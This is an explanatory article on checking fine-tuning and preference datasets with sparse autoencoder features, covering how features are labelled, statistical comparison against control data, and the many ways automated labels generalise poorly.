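# Checking fine-tuning data with sparse autoencoder features, and how far automated and human feature labels agree

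## Fine-tuning data, sparse autoencoder features and how features get their labels

Fine-tuning takes a language model that has already learned to predict text and trains it further on a smaller set of examples meant to change how it behaves. This fine-tuning dataset can contain hundreds of thousands of conversations. Nobody reads them all, and the dataset's makers tend to know what they meant to include better than what it actually contains. One way to examine the data is with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that represents a model's internal activity as a few active features out of many thousands. Each feature usually has a short label written by another language model. People checking a dataset this way read these labels, so the check depends on how accurately the labels describe the features.

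### What the training does

In supervised fine-tuning, each example is a prompt with a response, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the response more probable after that prompt. The model is trained on every token (a word or a piece of one) in the response, including the tone and closing pleasantry as well as the answer. Preference training uses a preference dataset, in which each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected response. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one while keeping the model close to its starting point.

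Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use a standard result to show why this can go wrong. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $r(x,y)$ the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\beta$ the strength of the pull back towards $\pi_0$, and $Z(x)$ a factor that makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one, then the ideal end point of training, $\pi_{new}$, satisfies

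$$\frac{\pi_{new}(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The reward is one number, but people prefer a response for several properties at once. Bhalla and colleagues assume that these properties are statistically independent and write the reward as a sum, $r = \sum_i \log c_i(x,y)$, where $c_i$ scores how strongly the response expresses concept $i$. The sum doesn't distinguish intended concepts from unintended ones. If the chosen responses happen to contain more bold type, the sum includes a term for bold type as well as one for helpfulness, and training increases both.

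Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that worked answers to mathematics problems in the data used to fine-tune Tulu-3 from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B often included the sentence "I hope it is correct", which adds nothing to the mathematics. The sentence came from a formatting instruction that the dataset's makers had given to the model that generated the answers, and it is unclear whether they wanted Tulu-3 to learn the sentence. Tulu-3 did learn it, and also produced it on some programming prompts, whereas Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own fine-tuned version, never produced it.

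A habit can also enter the data from an earlier round of training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward favoured answers mentioning goblins or gremlins over answers to the same problem without them. The reward applied only under that personality, but mentions of the creatures increased at nearly the same relative rate outside it. OpenAI later found many examples containing the two words in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. By then users and staff had complained, so the investigators knew which words to search for. SAE features are attractive because they allow investigators to search the data without knowing the words in advance.

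### From activations to features

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers turns every token into a long vector of numbers, the token's activations. The individual numbers (neurons) are hard to read, because many respond to several unrelated things. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give the usual explanation, superposition: the model represents more properties than it has neurons by spreading each property over a combination of them. An SAE is an attempt to undo the mixing. It has an encoder and a decoder:

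$$h(z) = \sigma(zW_{enc} + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat z = h(z)W_{dec} + b_{dec}.$$

Here $z$ is the activation vector of one token at one layer, with $d$ entries. The encoder turns it into a code $h(z)$ with $m$ entries, where $m$ is much larger than $d$, and the function $\sigma$ (in the simplest design, ReLU) sets negative values to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild $z$ from the code. Each of the $m$ entries is a feature, and a feature fires on a token when its entry is above zero. The $W$ matrices and $b$ vectors come from training, which minimises

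$$L(z) = \lVert z-\hat z\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert h(z)\rVert_1.$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity in the code, which makes the autoencoder sparse by forcing it to rebuild each vector from a handful of features. Without this sparsity penalty, the code has so many entries that the network could reproduce its input without separating anything. A high $\alpha$ loses information, while a low one lets so many features fire together that they become hard to interpret. Some newer designs, including the SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues train, drop the sparsity penalty and keep only the largest entries.

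The SAE's training loss doesn't measure meaning. In practice, the features of trained SAEs often match something a person can name, but there are exceptions.

The table below uses the sentence "Sorry, I can't advise you on the lease." as an example. Its numbers are invented, and the names in the first column are labels that somebody has already attached to the features.

| Feature | Sorry | I | can't | advise | you | on | the | lease | Maximum |
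|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.1 |
| Declining a request | 0.5 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| Legal matters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Addressing the reader | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |

For the token "lease", the decoder reconstructs the activations as 2.7 times the direction for legal matters, plus 0.6 times the direction for declining, plus the constant $b_{dec}$. The other features contribute nothing. The feature for declining can be active on "lease" because a token's activations carry information about the words before it.

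*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) examines four features that fired together on the word "growing" in a very small model. Two of them tracked the word's "-ing" form. The example is simple because so few features fired. Usually more fire at once, and some of them can't be interpreted as part of the word's meaning.

### One profile per document

A dataset consists of documents, so the token-level numbers need condensing. Jiang and colleagues take, for each feature, the highest value it reaches on any token of the document:

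$$v_i = \max_t\, h_i(z_t).$$

In the toy case, this gives the last column of the table, with a zero for every feature that never fired. Their SAE has 65,536 features, so each document becomes a profile of 65,536 numbers, nearly all zero. Recording only whether each feature fired makes it easy to count the share of documents in which it fires. That share can then be compared with the share in a control dataset, which is comparable text without the intended concepts.

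Because the method studies the text, the model that reads it does not have to be the model being trained or the one that wrote the text. Jiang and colleagues use Llama 3.3 70B as the reader model for answers from Grok-4, GPT-5 and others. Researchers can therefore use the same SAE and labels for any number of datasets. But if the SAE learned no feature for a concept, that concept will not appear under its own label, no matter how common it is in the data.

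Taking the maximum can also give the same apology value to a document with one "sorry" and a document that apologises throughout. To preserve some of the difference, *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) records the average over tokens alongside the maximum, separately for the prompt and the solution. Longer responses also give every feature more tokens on which to fire. Bhalla and colleagues point out that a feature may therefore be associated with the chosen responses in a preference dataset merely because those responses are longer, so in one analysis they subtract the dataset-wide tendency. In another, they profile the two responses in each pair and take the difference. If the rejected answer in the toy case had explained the lease without apologising, the apology feature would score +4.1 for that pair.

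### How a feature gets its label

After an SAE is trained, each of its features has only an index, and a person or a program has to write the label. For example, feature 30037 in the SAE that Jiang and colleagues use has the label "model is stuck in repetitive output loop".

To label features, researchers first run the reader model and its SAE over a large body of text and record where each feature fires. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) used ten million tokens of web text for this. They then sample passages for each feature. Jiang and colleagues draw ten in which the feature fires, with the tokens it fires on marked, and ten in which it does not. They ask a language model for the most specific property that the first ten share and the second ten lack, and tell it to consider the words leading up to the marked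 tokens as well as the tokens themselves. The model returns a phrase and a sentence of explanation. Researchers store the phrase under the feature's index and look it up whenever the feature fires, so the same phrase appears on legal contracts and chat logs, whatever text the labeller saw. Jiang and colleagues began with 61,521 stored labels from Goodfire, the company that supplied the SAE, and had a model write new ones for the features that mattered most in a given comparison.

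The label depends on which passages the labelling model sees. The simplest method uses only the passages on which the feature fires most strongly. Paulo and colleagues found that this gives clear labels that miss much of the weaker firing, while sampling across the whole range gives labels that cover more but can be vague. Recent work combines the two methods. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) supplies up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the range. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) pairs the strongest examples with a random sample, and its prompt to the labelling model includes the warning "Forced labels are worse than honest abstention." According to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the label is typically a description of 10 to 20 tokens, which a model then scores by trying to predict from it where the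 feature fires.

A human label comes from a person who has seen the same kind of passages and writes a description or picks a category. At best, people can label a sample of the features this way, because there are so many. Paulo and colleagues estimate that Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for two of Google's models, would need tens of millions of labels. Trust in the automated labels for the remaining features has to be based on the sample.

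Automated labelling was applied to neurons before SAE features. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 describe individual neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. According to OpenAI's post of the same title, GPT-4 wrote and scored descriptions for all 307,200 neurons, and the vast majority scored poorly. Over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, the level at which a description accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activity. Part of the problem was that some neurons respond to unrelated things, which no short phrase can describe. SAE features seemed more promising. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues labelled features of Anthropic's Claude in much the same way. Paulo and colleagues built an open pipeline for labelling millions of features, and concluded that features are much easier to interpret than neurons.

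### Three questions inside one label

A feature is a quantity that the encoder computes, and a concept is a property of text that a person can name. A label is a claim that the feature tracks the concept. (Jiang and colleagues instead call the computed quantity a "latent" and use "feature" for the property.) Suppose a check finds that a feature labelled "legal advice" fires in 12% of a dataset's responses. Interpreting this result involves at least three separate questions, although it is natural to read it as a single statement about what the data contain and even what a model will learn from them.

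A computation shows whether the feature fires on a given text. Anyone who repeats the run with the same reader model, layer and threshold should get the same 12%.

It is much less certain that the label correctly describes what makes the feature fire, because the label generalises from perhaps twenty passages to all text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applies a strict standard, under which a unit should fire on all texts that refer to the concept and no others. Even the most confident of GPT-4's neuron descriptions had high error rates by that standard. For example, the "legal matters" feature might fire on a network manual, where a "lease" is the temporary assignment of an address to a computer, or fail to fire on a page of advice about wills. The second error is worse for someone who wants to show that a dataset is free of legal advice.

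Even a perfect label can't establish whether training on the text will teach the concept, because that depends on a different model, whose weights are changing. If legal advice appears equally in the chosen and rejected responses, preference training is unlikely to increase it much, and a model that already gives such advice freely may hardly change. Training can also spread a pattern to other subjects, as when Tulu-3 carried a stock phrase from mathematics into programming. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tests whether a neuron causally mediates the concept inside a model, but that model has already been trained. Bhalla and colleagues treat the features that separate chosen from rejected responses as hypotheses about what a model will learn, then test them by running the training.

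Researchers disagree about how far to trust feature labels. Some think that reading many labelled features together can show what a dataset contains, including things nobody thought to look for. Others treat an automated label as a hypothesis and would draw no conclusions from it until it passes a test on held-out text, which is text that wasn't used to write the label. A third group would check the dataset without feature labels, for instance with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations from labelled examples to detect one chosen concept.

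## The view that labelled features can show what a dataset contains

People who hold this view accept that some labels are wrong, but argue that a dataset check doesn't depend on any single label. An SAE supplies tens of thousands of candidate concepts, so nobody has to guess in advance what might be in the data. The person running the check uses the features that are unusually common in the dataset to find a manageable number of documents, and reading those documents exposes many of the bad labels. Jiang and colleagues developed a detailed version of this check and tested it on data whose contents they already knew.

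### The check, step by step

Suppose a company wants to fine-tune a model to answer customer complaints and has collected 2,000 replies. Before anyone looks at a feature, staff write down the intended concepts, which are that the replies should apologise and be brief. They do this first because someone who has seen an unexpected feature at the top of a ranking can easily decide that it was intended.

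The company then needs a control dataset, so it has an ordinary assistant model answer the same 2,000 complaints. Using the same complaints ensures that any differences come from the replies. Jiang and colleagues likewise use the same prompts when they compare models. The choice of control limits what the check can reveal. If the assistant model is as polite as the company's staff, the check will not show politeness as a difference, even if it is common in both sets.

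Staff run both sets through a reader model and its SAE. For each feature $i$ they compute $f_i$, the share of documents in which it fires on at least one token, and take the difference:

$$d_i = f_i(\text{dataset}) - f_i(\text{control}).$$

When there are several controls, Jiang and colleagues subtract the highest of the control shares, so a feature ranks high only if it is more common in the dataset than in every control. They keep the 200 features with the largest differences, excluding any with a difference below three percentage points.

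In the company's data, a feature labelled "expressions of apology" fires in 62% of the replies and 20% of the control replies. A feature labelled "religious language" fires in 9% and 1%. Nobody put religion on the list, so staff want to know whether the 8-point difference could be chance. If the two sets had the same underlying rate, the best estimate of it would be 5%, and the standard error of the difference would be

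$$\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2000}+\tfrac{1}{2000}\right)} \approx 0.0069.$$

The observed difference in religious language is 11.6 standard errors, which gives a p-value below $10^{-30}$. But the company has tested some 60,000 features, and at the usual 5% level, about 3,000 of them could appear to differ even if the two sets had the same contents. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. A feature then needs a p-value below $0.05/60{,}000$, or about $8 \times 10^{-7}$. This corresponds to a difference of 4.9 standard errors, which the difference in religious language easily exceeds.

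The difference needed for statistical significance depends on how common the feature is. With this much data, about 3.4 points would be enough for a feature with an average rate of 5%, while a feature that fires in half of all documents needs nearly 8. A fixed three-point cut-off therefore isn't a significance test. Jiang and colleagues use it only to shorten the list, and check the remaining candidates in another way, described below. The calculation also assumes that the replies are independent. If a single employee wrote all 180 replies in which the religious feature fires, the result reflects one person's habit, although the model would still be trained on all 180.

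A small p-value does not show whether the label is right. Staff still have to compare the labels with their list and then read the text. Labels seldom use the same words as the list, so staff have to judge which ones mean the same thing. One concept may also have several features. When Jiang and colleagues searched for text that gets stuck repeating itself, the three best-matching features all had labels about a model in a repetitive loop. In their search tests, combining several related features worked better than relying almost entirely on the single best match, which worked poorly on every dataset. They attributed the poor results to narrow and imprecise labels. This supports the argument that features are more trustworthy together than one at a time.

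For the religious feature, staff read 50 of the 180 replies. Forty-six end with "God bless", and the other four mention a shop in Church Street. The label is good enough, and the true share is nearer 8% than 9%. They have less luck with a feature labelled "transitions in formal text". It fires on commas, colons and the word "however", and no two people agree on what the passages have in common. The results so far are:

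| Concept or label | Company's replies | Control replies | What staff find in the text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 62% | 20% | Apologies for late or faulty goods | Intended and found |
| Brevity | no feature | no feature | Nothing to read | Intended and missing |
| Religious language | 9% | 1% | "God bless" at the end of replies | Found and unintended |
| Transitions in formal text | 31% | 18% | No common property | Unclear |

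Jiang and colleagues automate much of the reading. After relabelling the top features, they have a language model condense the labels into at most ten hypotheses about the dataset, telling it to disregard any feature whose label doesn't fit the tokens it fires on. Another model call then judges every document for each hypothesised property. Their reported percentages come from these judgements, so a poor label can waste effort or hide a finding but can't by itself produce a false percentage, although the judging model can still make mistakes.

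### Known differences and the cost of finding them

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the ranking recovers real differences by running it on two collections where the differences were already known. In the first, they compared film descriptions from each genre with 500 descriptions from outside it. In the second, they compared 500 chatbot answers with versions that GPT-4o had rewritten in 13 tones. GPT-5 then compared the five top-ranked labels with the true genre or tone, scoring 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related meaning and 0 for an unrelated one. The average score was 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones.

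These averages include partial credit, so they don't mean that three quarters of the labels were correct. For the casual tone, the top label described slang and informal speech and scored 1. For "organized", it was "Q/A transition points in educational content" and scored 0.5. For "imaginative", it described groups gathering to share stories and scored 0. A storytelling feature might fire on imaginative prose, but a person who didn't already know the tone was imaginative would probably report that the dataset is about people gathering to tell stories.

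Asking a language model to name a single large difference between two datasets is simpler than using an SAE, and works about as well or better. When Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-5 the two datasets and asked for the main difference in a sentence, it scored 0.90 on genres and 0.78 on tones.

The SAE did better on larger comparisons. In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues used 1,000 prompts to look for what distinguished each of three recent models, including Grok-4, from nine others. The SAE method used 3.5 million tokens, while two methods in which a language model read the responses and described the differences used 25.3 and 27.5 million. The SAE's hypotheses also passed the judge's check more often and tended to be more specific. The features pointed to habits such as asking a clarifying question, while a language model reported broad qualities such as flawed reasoning.

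The savings are modest for a company that makes a single check of one dataset against one control. In the closest experiments, where Jiang and colleagues compared two sets of responses, the SAE method used roughly half as many tokens as the alternatives (700,000 against 1.3 to 1.7 million in one case). Its hypotheses passed the judge's check about as often as the others and covered a similar or slightly smaller share of the responses. The token count also leaves out the work of building the SAE and writing its original labels, which Goodfire had already done. The savings grow if the company tests every new version of its data against the same controls, because it can store and reuse the feature profiles, whereas a language model has to reread the text for each comparison.

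### Concepts that occur together

Comparing features one at a time can miss a habit that appears only in certain situations. To find these, Jiang and colleagues use normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). If $P(i)$ is the share of documents in which feature $i$ fires, and $P(i,j)$ the share in which $i$ and $j$ both fire, then

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\log P(i,j)}.$$

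The numerator compares how often the two features fire together with how often they would if they were unrelated. The denominator scales the result so that 0 means no relation, 1 means neither feature ever fires without the other, and −1 is the limit for features that never fire together.

Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 complaints in the invented example mention a death in the family, and that 80 of these receive a reply in which the religious feature fires. If the two were unrelated, the expected number would be 9. The NPMI is

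$$\frac{\log\,(0.04/0.0045)}{-\log 0.04} \approx 0.68.$$

The company now knows that 9% of its replies contain religious language and that much of this language appears in condolences. The second fact is more useful, because staff can then decide whether they want a model that answers bereaved customers in this way.

A set of 65,536 features has more than two billion pairs, and most of the strongly related ones are uninteresting. Jiang and colleagues look for pairs with a high NPMI whose labels have little semantic overlap, which removes pairs such as "dog" and "pet". They also discard labels about syntax. In real data they can drop pairs that mostly fire on the same or neighbouring tokens, since these are often one concept under two labels. This filtering relies on the labels, so a wrong label can remove an interesting pair or keep a trivial one.

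To test the measure, the researchers mixed ten generated texts into 990 from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. The ten contained unusual combinations: Croatian with many emojis, the rules of baseball in slang, and conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. Feature pairs that matched these combinations were among those with high NPMI and dissimilar labels. A language model that read the same texts and listed up to ten correlations found the combinations only some of the time, and shuffling the order of the texts could change its answer. In a larger test with 10,000 texts, of which 0.5% were planted, the language model found the Croatian combination in two of ten batches and the baseball combination in four. When 1% were planted, it found the baseball combination in all ten batches but the Croatian one in only one.

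The comparison favours the SAE somewhat. Jiang and colleagues counted a pair as a match if its labels contained keywords they had chosen knowing what they had planted. For the Croatian texts, a label mentioning Russian or Slavic languages would count as a match. Someone who didn't know what had been planted would have had to notice that pair in a longer list of candidates and open the documents behind it. The test shows that the planted combinations appear in the list even when only a handful of texts contain them.

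Jiang and colleagues' search of the data used to fine-tune Tulu-3 is better evidence for the method, because nobody had planted anything in the data. In a sample of 10,000 examples, features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a notation for typesetting formulas) in the prompts occurred together with features for "hope" in the responses. The connection was hard to understand from the labels alone, but when they read the examples, they found the stock sentence "I hope it is correct". By making further comparisons within the data, they identified five properties of prompts that might go with the sentence, such as having several parts or mentioning a character. They then wrote new prompts with and without each property to see what Tulu-3 had learned. The model used the sentence most readily on problems with several parts and a character, a more precise finding than that it had picked up a phrase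 from mathematics.

They also had a language model read the same 10,000 examples in batches. It listed 100 correlations, none involving the stock sentence. Typical examples were that requests for JSON, a data format, get JSON replies and that mathematics problems get step-by-step derivations. These are true but predictable. The SAE search worked because it ranked pairs by how often they occurred together, whether or not the connection made sense.

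### Preference data

In a preference dataset, the two responses to a prompt can each act as a control for the other. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use this by representing each response as an embedding, a single vector for the whole text, and subtracting one from the other. They then train a small SAE on the differences, with 32 features, about four of which are active for any pair. A feature's value is positive when the first response has more of the property and negative when the second does.

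GPT-5 labels each feature from five response pairs for which the feature has large values. For each of 300 other pairs, a smaller model then picks the response that better fits the label. Movva and colleagues keep a label only if these choices correlate significantly with the feature's values after a Bonferroni correction. On average, about 20 of the 32 labels pass. The test is fairly lenient, since a correlation of about 0.18 is enough with 300 pairs and 32 features.

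In the last step, they estimate how each feature relates to people's choices:

$$\Pr(\text{first response chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell_\Delta).$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$, $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. Including the word count keeps a feature from getting credit just because people like longer answers.

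The method examines what a model could learn from a dataset separately from what the annotators prefer. If both responses in every pair are equally formal, votes cannot reveal a preference about formality. Movva and colleagues compare two of the datasets they studied, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose annotators received identically worded requests to start conversations about values. PRISM's pairs differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model answers, while Community Alignment's differ in topic and in the values they express. This is probably because PRISM took its responses from 21 different models, whereas Community Alignment had one model write four answers with deliberately diverse values. A developer can run this part of the check before paying annotators to vote.

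The other five datasets were HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, Reddit comments, the preference data for Tulu 3, and votes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and programming, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. The strongest effect in the LMArena data was a preference against refusals. Responses that refused had a predicted win rate 31 points lower than those that didn't. The examples with the largest feature values were mostly proper refusals of toxic requests, and the response that voters preferred was often unsafe. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered the win rate by 14 points. A developer who mixes the two datasets would be training on contradictory preferences.

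Community Alignment shows why people still need to read the text as well as the feature labels. Responses that emphasised environmental sustainability did 34 points worse, and the examples suggest this was because they brought up sustainability when the question had nothing to do with it. The label was accurate, but someone who read only the label could wrongly conclude that the annotators were hostile to environmentalism, when three quarters of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

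Movva and colleagues also compared their features with the explanations some Community Alignment annotators had written for choosing a response. GPT-5 judged that the explanation matched at least one of the four active features in 60.4% of 5,000 pairs. The figure was 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features, so a good part of the matching comes from labels broad enough to fit almost any explanation. The 27-point gap is still large, given that people often describe their reasons briefly or badly.

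Three machine-learning researchers from outside the project rated 47 labels from five datasets. By the median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful. The raters judged whether each label was clear and whether they could tell if a response had the property it named. They weren't asked whether the label correctly described the feature, so a label could be rated clear and still be wrong.

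A more practical test of the features is to use them to find and correct bad data. Movva and colleagues took the LMArena pairs with the largest values on the refusal feature and swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of them. They trained a reward model, which scores responses for use in later training, on the original data and on the altered data. Accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Performance on the other subjects stayed within the margin of error. An accuracy of 46.2% is still poor, and the experiment tested a reward model rather than a chatbot, but the feature did locate the pairs that were lowering safety accuracy. Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a language model reads pairs and proposes the principles behind people's choices, didn't reveal the preference for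 unsafe answers. Across five datasets, 28 of its 50 leading principles had a statistically significant relation to people's choices, compared with 43 of the 50 leading SAE features.

Feature profiles can also help to choose training data. In *Follow the Features*, Swift and Psounis (2026) rank features by how strongly and consistently they fire across a dataset. They keep the top four features, add a fifth at random for variety, and pick the 100 examples that score highest on these five. The results were mixed. For Qwen 3 8B on the Alpaca dataset, training on these 100 examples gave a combined score of 20.5, against 18.9 for the full dataset, but two selection methods that don't use SAE features reached 22.6 and 21.7. For Llama 3.1 8B on UltraChat, the feature-based choice came first, though every method scored below 2. The same four features topped the ranking for both datasets, so a ranking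 made without a control dataset may pick out features that are prominent in any set of instructions.

### When a feature is missing

The company in the invented example wanted brief replies, and a quick word count shows that the replies are brief, with a median of 45 words against 160 in the control. None of the labels mentions brevity, because the SAE had no feature for it. Features fire on individual tokens, and brevity is a property of a whole reply, so an SAE could easily lack one for it.

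A similar problem arose when Jiang and colleagues used features to search a collection of chatbot responses. For the query about brief and concise responses, the best-matching label was "Instructions requesting brief or concise responses", which describes the request rather than the response. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the relevant documents were ranked, the SAE scored 0.43, and a search with ordinary embeddings and expanded queries scored 0.66. Other properties of form did not cause this problem. For responses that repeat themselves, the SAE scored 0.53 and the embeddings 0.13, because the embeddings returned text about repetition while the features found text that repeated itself.

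Of the SAE's 65,536 features, 4,015 had no stored label, and these gaps may not be random. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this may be because Goodfire removed "a significant portion of harmful features" before releasing the SAE. Removing them may be sensible in a product that lets people steer a model, but it takes away the labels that someone checking a fine-tuning dataset would most want. One of the worst search results on the Pile was for sexually explicit text, where the SAE scored 0.06 and the embeddings 0.44. A gap in the harmful features would explain the SAE's low score, although a badly matched label could too.

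Even where a feature exists, it can fail to fire. Jiang and colleagues mention feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a more general one should cover. A feature for apologies might not fire on "my condolences" because another feature handles condolences. The SAE's training data also matters. Theirs was trained on a million chatbot conversations and worked better on chat and similar text than on specialised material. A smaller SAE leaves out more. Much of what the HH-RLHF annotators responded to had no feature among the 32 that Movva and colleagues trained. Those features captured only 30% of a reward model's improvement over guessing when predicting people's choices, compared with 93% for LMArena.

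A check can therefore support "this dataset contains religious language" far better than "this dataset contains no insults". To support the second claim, the company would first have to show that the SAE can detect insults. It could write 20 insulting replies, add them to the control dataset and see whether any feature activates mainly on them. If none does, a count of zero in the real data is not evidence that insults are absent. If one does, a low count is some evidence that the data contain few or no insults, at least of the sort that staff thought to write.

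## The view that an automated label is a hypothesis until it is tested

A label can accurately describe the few passages it was based on and still be wrong about a new dataset. People who hold this view therefore want to test each label on held-out text before relying on it. They agree that reading the documents that activate a feature helps, but point out that this exposes only one kind of error.

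In the invented company's data, the feature labelled "expressions of apology" fires in 1,240 of the 2,000 replies. Staff who read 50 of those will notice if the feature also fires on something else, but they will learn nothing about the 760 replies where it doesn't fire. If they also read 50 of the 760 and ten contain an apology such as "we regret the delay", then about 150 of the 760 probably do, and the true share of replies with an apology is nearer 70% than 62%. This works because apologies are common. If a feature for insults misses 20 insulting replies out of 2,000, a random sample of 50 replies has only about a 40% chance of containing any of them.

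### Labels that fit the examples but not the feature

Many labels are wrong because the labelling model saw only the feature's strongest activations. A check that counts any firing gives weak activations the same weight. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, checked by hand 60 labels from Neuronpedia, a public directory of SAE features, and found that 92% described the feature's strongest examples at least partly. Karne then checked each label against another sentence, one on which the feature had fired in English and Russian but not in Serbian. The labelled concept was missing from 42% of these sentences. Because Karne selected sentences this way, 42% isn't a general error rate. In a similar example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands.

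Some labels are too broad. Neuronpedia's label for one feature of the model Qwen3-4b described English negative contractions with "n't". Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, ran test sentences through the model and found that the feature fired on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't". Someone who trusted the label could see that the feature rarely fired on a dataset and conclude that the text was formal, even if it contained many uses of "don't".

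Other labels are too narrow, or name the wrong property. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce some of Anthropic's feature results on a public model, Llama 3.1 8B. Some results held up well. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on text about coffee in English, German and Japanese. But in a later layer, a feature labelled "references to coffee" fired on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin" when completing a sentence about a funeral. Another feature, labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", fired strongly on a photographer's exposure settings.

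A wrong label could make an undertaker's dataset seem to be about coffee, or a photography course seem to be about hazards. Staff would catch both mistakes when they opened the documents. Comparing the data with a control dataset removes some other mistakes. For example, one feature labeled as being about climate change fired on more than 96% of all tokens, so it would appear in nearly every document of both datasets, and the difference would be close to zero. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples to show that failures are easy to find, and they don't estimate how common they are.

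A feature can also have several meanings. Han and colleagues found one in Qwen3-4b that fires on "amnesty", "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong". A short label has to leave out some of these meanings or become too vague to use. If the label mentions only amnesties, a set of articles about Neil Armstrong will appear to discuss political pardons.

### One concept in several features

An SAE can also divide one concept among several features, which researchers call feature splitting. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Ronge and colleagues found five features with labels about coffee. One label mentioned cafés and coffee culture, and another mentioned drinks, particularly wine and coffee. For each label, the researchers wrote ten words or phrases that fit it better than the other four, such as "WiFi" and "Urban roast bar" for cafés, and measured how strongly all five features fired on each list.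 If the labels described real divisions, each list should have activated its own feature most, but only two of the five lists did. On the list for wine and coffee, the drinks feature scored 0.48 on the researchers' combined scale, while a feature labelled "references to coffee and coffee-related experiences" scored 3.38.

A check that ranks features one at a time can miss a concept that is split across several features. Suppose 10% of a company's replies mention coffee, none of the control replies do, and each of five features fires on a different fifth of the mentions. Each feature then shows a difference of two percentage points, which is below the three-point cut-off that Jiang and colleagues use. Counting the replies in which any of the five fires would recover the full 10%, provided the labels show that the features belong together.

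The division between two features is sometimes arbitrary. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature of Gemma-2-9b that fires on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". It appears to skip "state", on which a second feature fires instead. A label for either feature can look accurate, and a reader would notice the gap only by comparing the two sets of examples.

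Kim and colleagues relate this to feature absorption, the problem that could keep an apology feature from firing on "my condolences". Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, give the example of a mathematics feature that doesn't fire on algebra because an algebra feature fires there. The cause is the pressure for sparsity in the SAE's training, as a small calculation can show. Suppose the activations for algebra contain two directions, $m$ for mathematics in general and $a$ for algebra in particular, each of length one and at right angles to the other. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs two activations of 1 to rebuild them, which costs $2\alpha$ in the sparsity penalty. If the algebra feature points diagonally between the two directions instead, one activation is enough:

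$$m + a = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{m+a}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \text{at a cost of } \sqrt{2}\,\alpha \approx 1.41\alpha.$$

Training favours the diagonal feature because it gives an equally good reconstruction with a lower penalty. In SAEs that keep only the largest entries, it also uses one fewer of the limited number of active entries. As a result, the mathematics feature can end up firing on geometry and statistics but not on algebra. A dataset of algebra exercises would then score close to zero for "mathematics". If the labelling model saw only geometry and statistics examples, nothing in them would show that algebra was an exception.

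### How often features fail to fire

Tian and colleagues measured how often features miss text on which they should fire. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages that activate it, including the ten that activate it most strongly. They asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts with the same property as these passages, then ran the new texts through the reader model. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires. This test resembles planting insults in the company's control dataset to see whether any feature detects them, but it can be done for thousands of features.

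Tian and colleagues left the feature's label out of the prompt. With the label included, a text's failure to activate the feature could have meant either that the label was wrong or that the feature was unreliable. In early trials, adding an automated label made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. After inspecting samples, the researchers attributed this to labels that were too general or imprecise.

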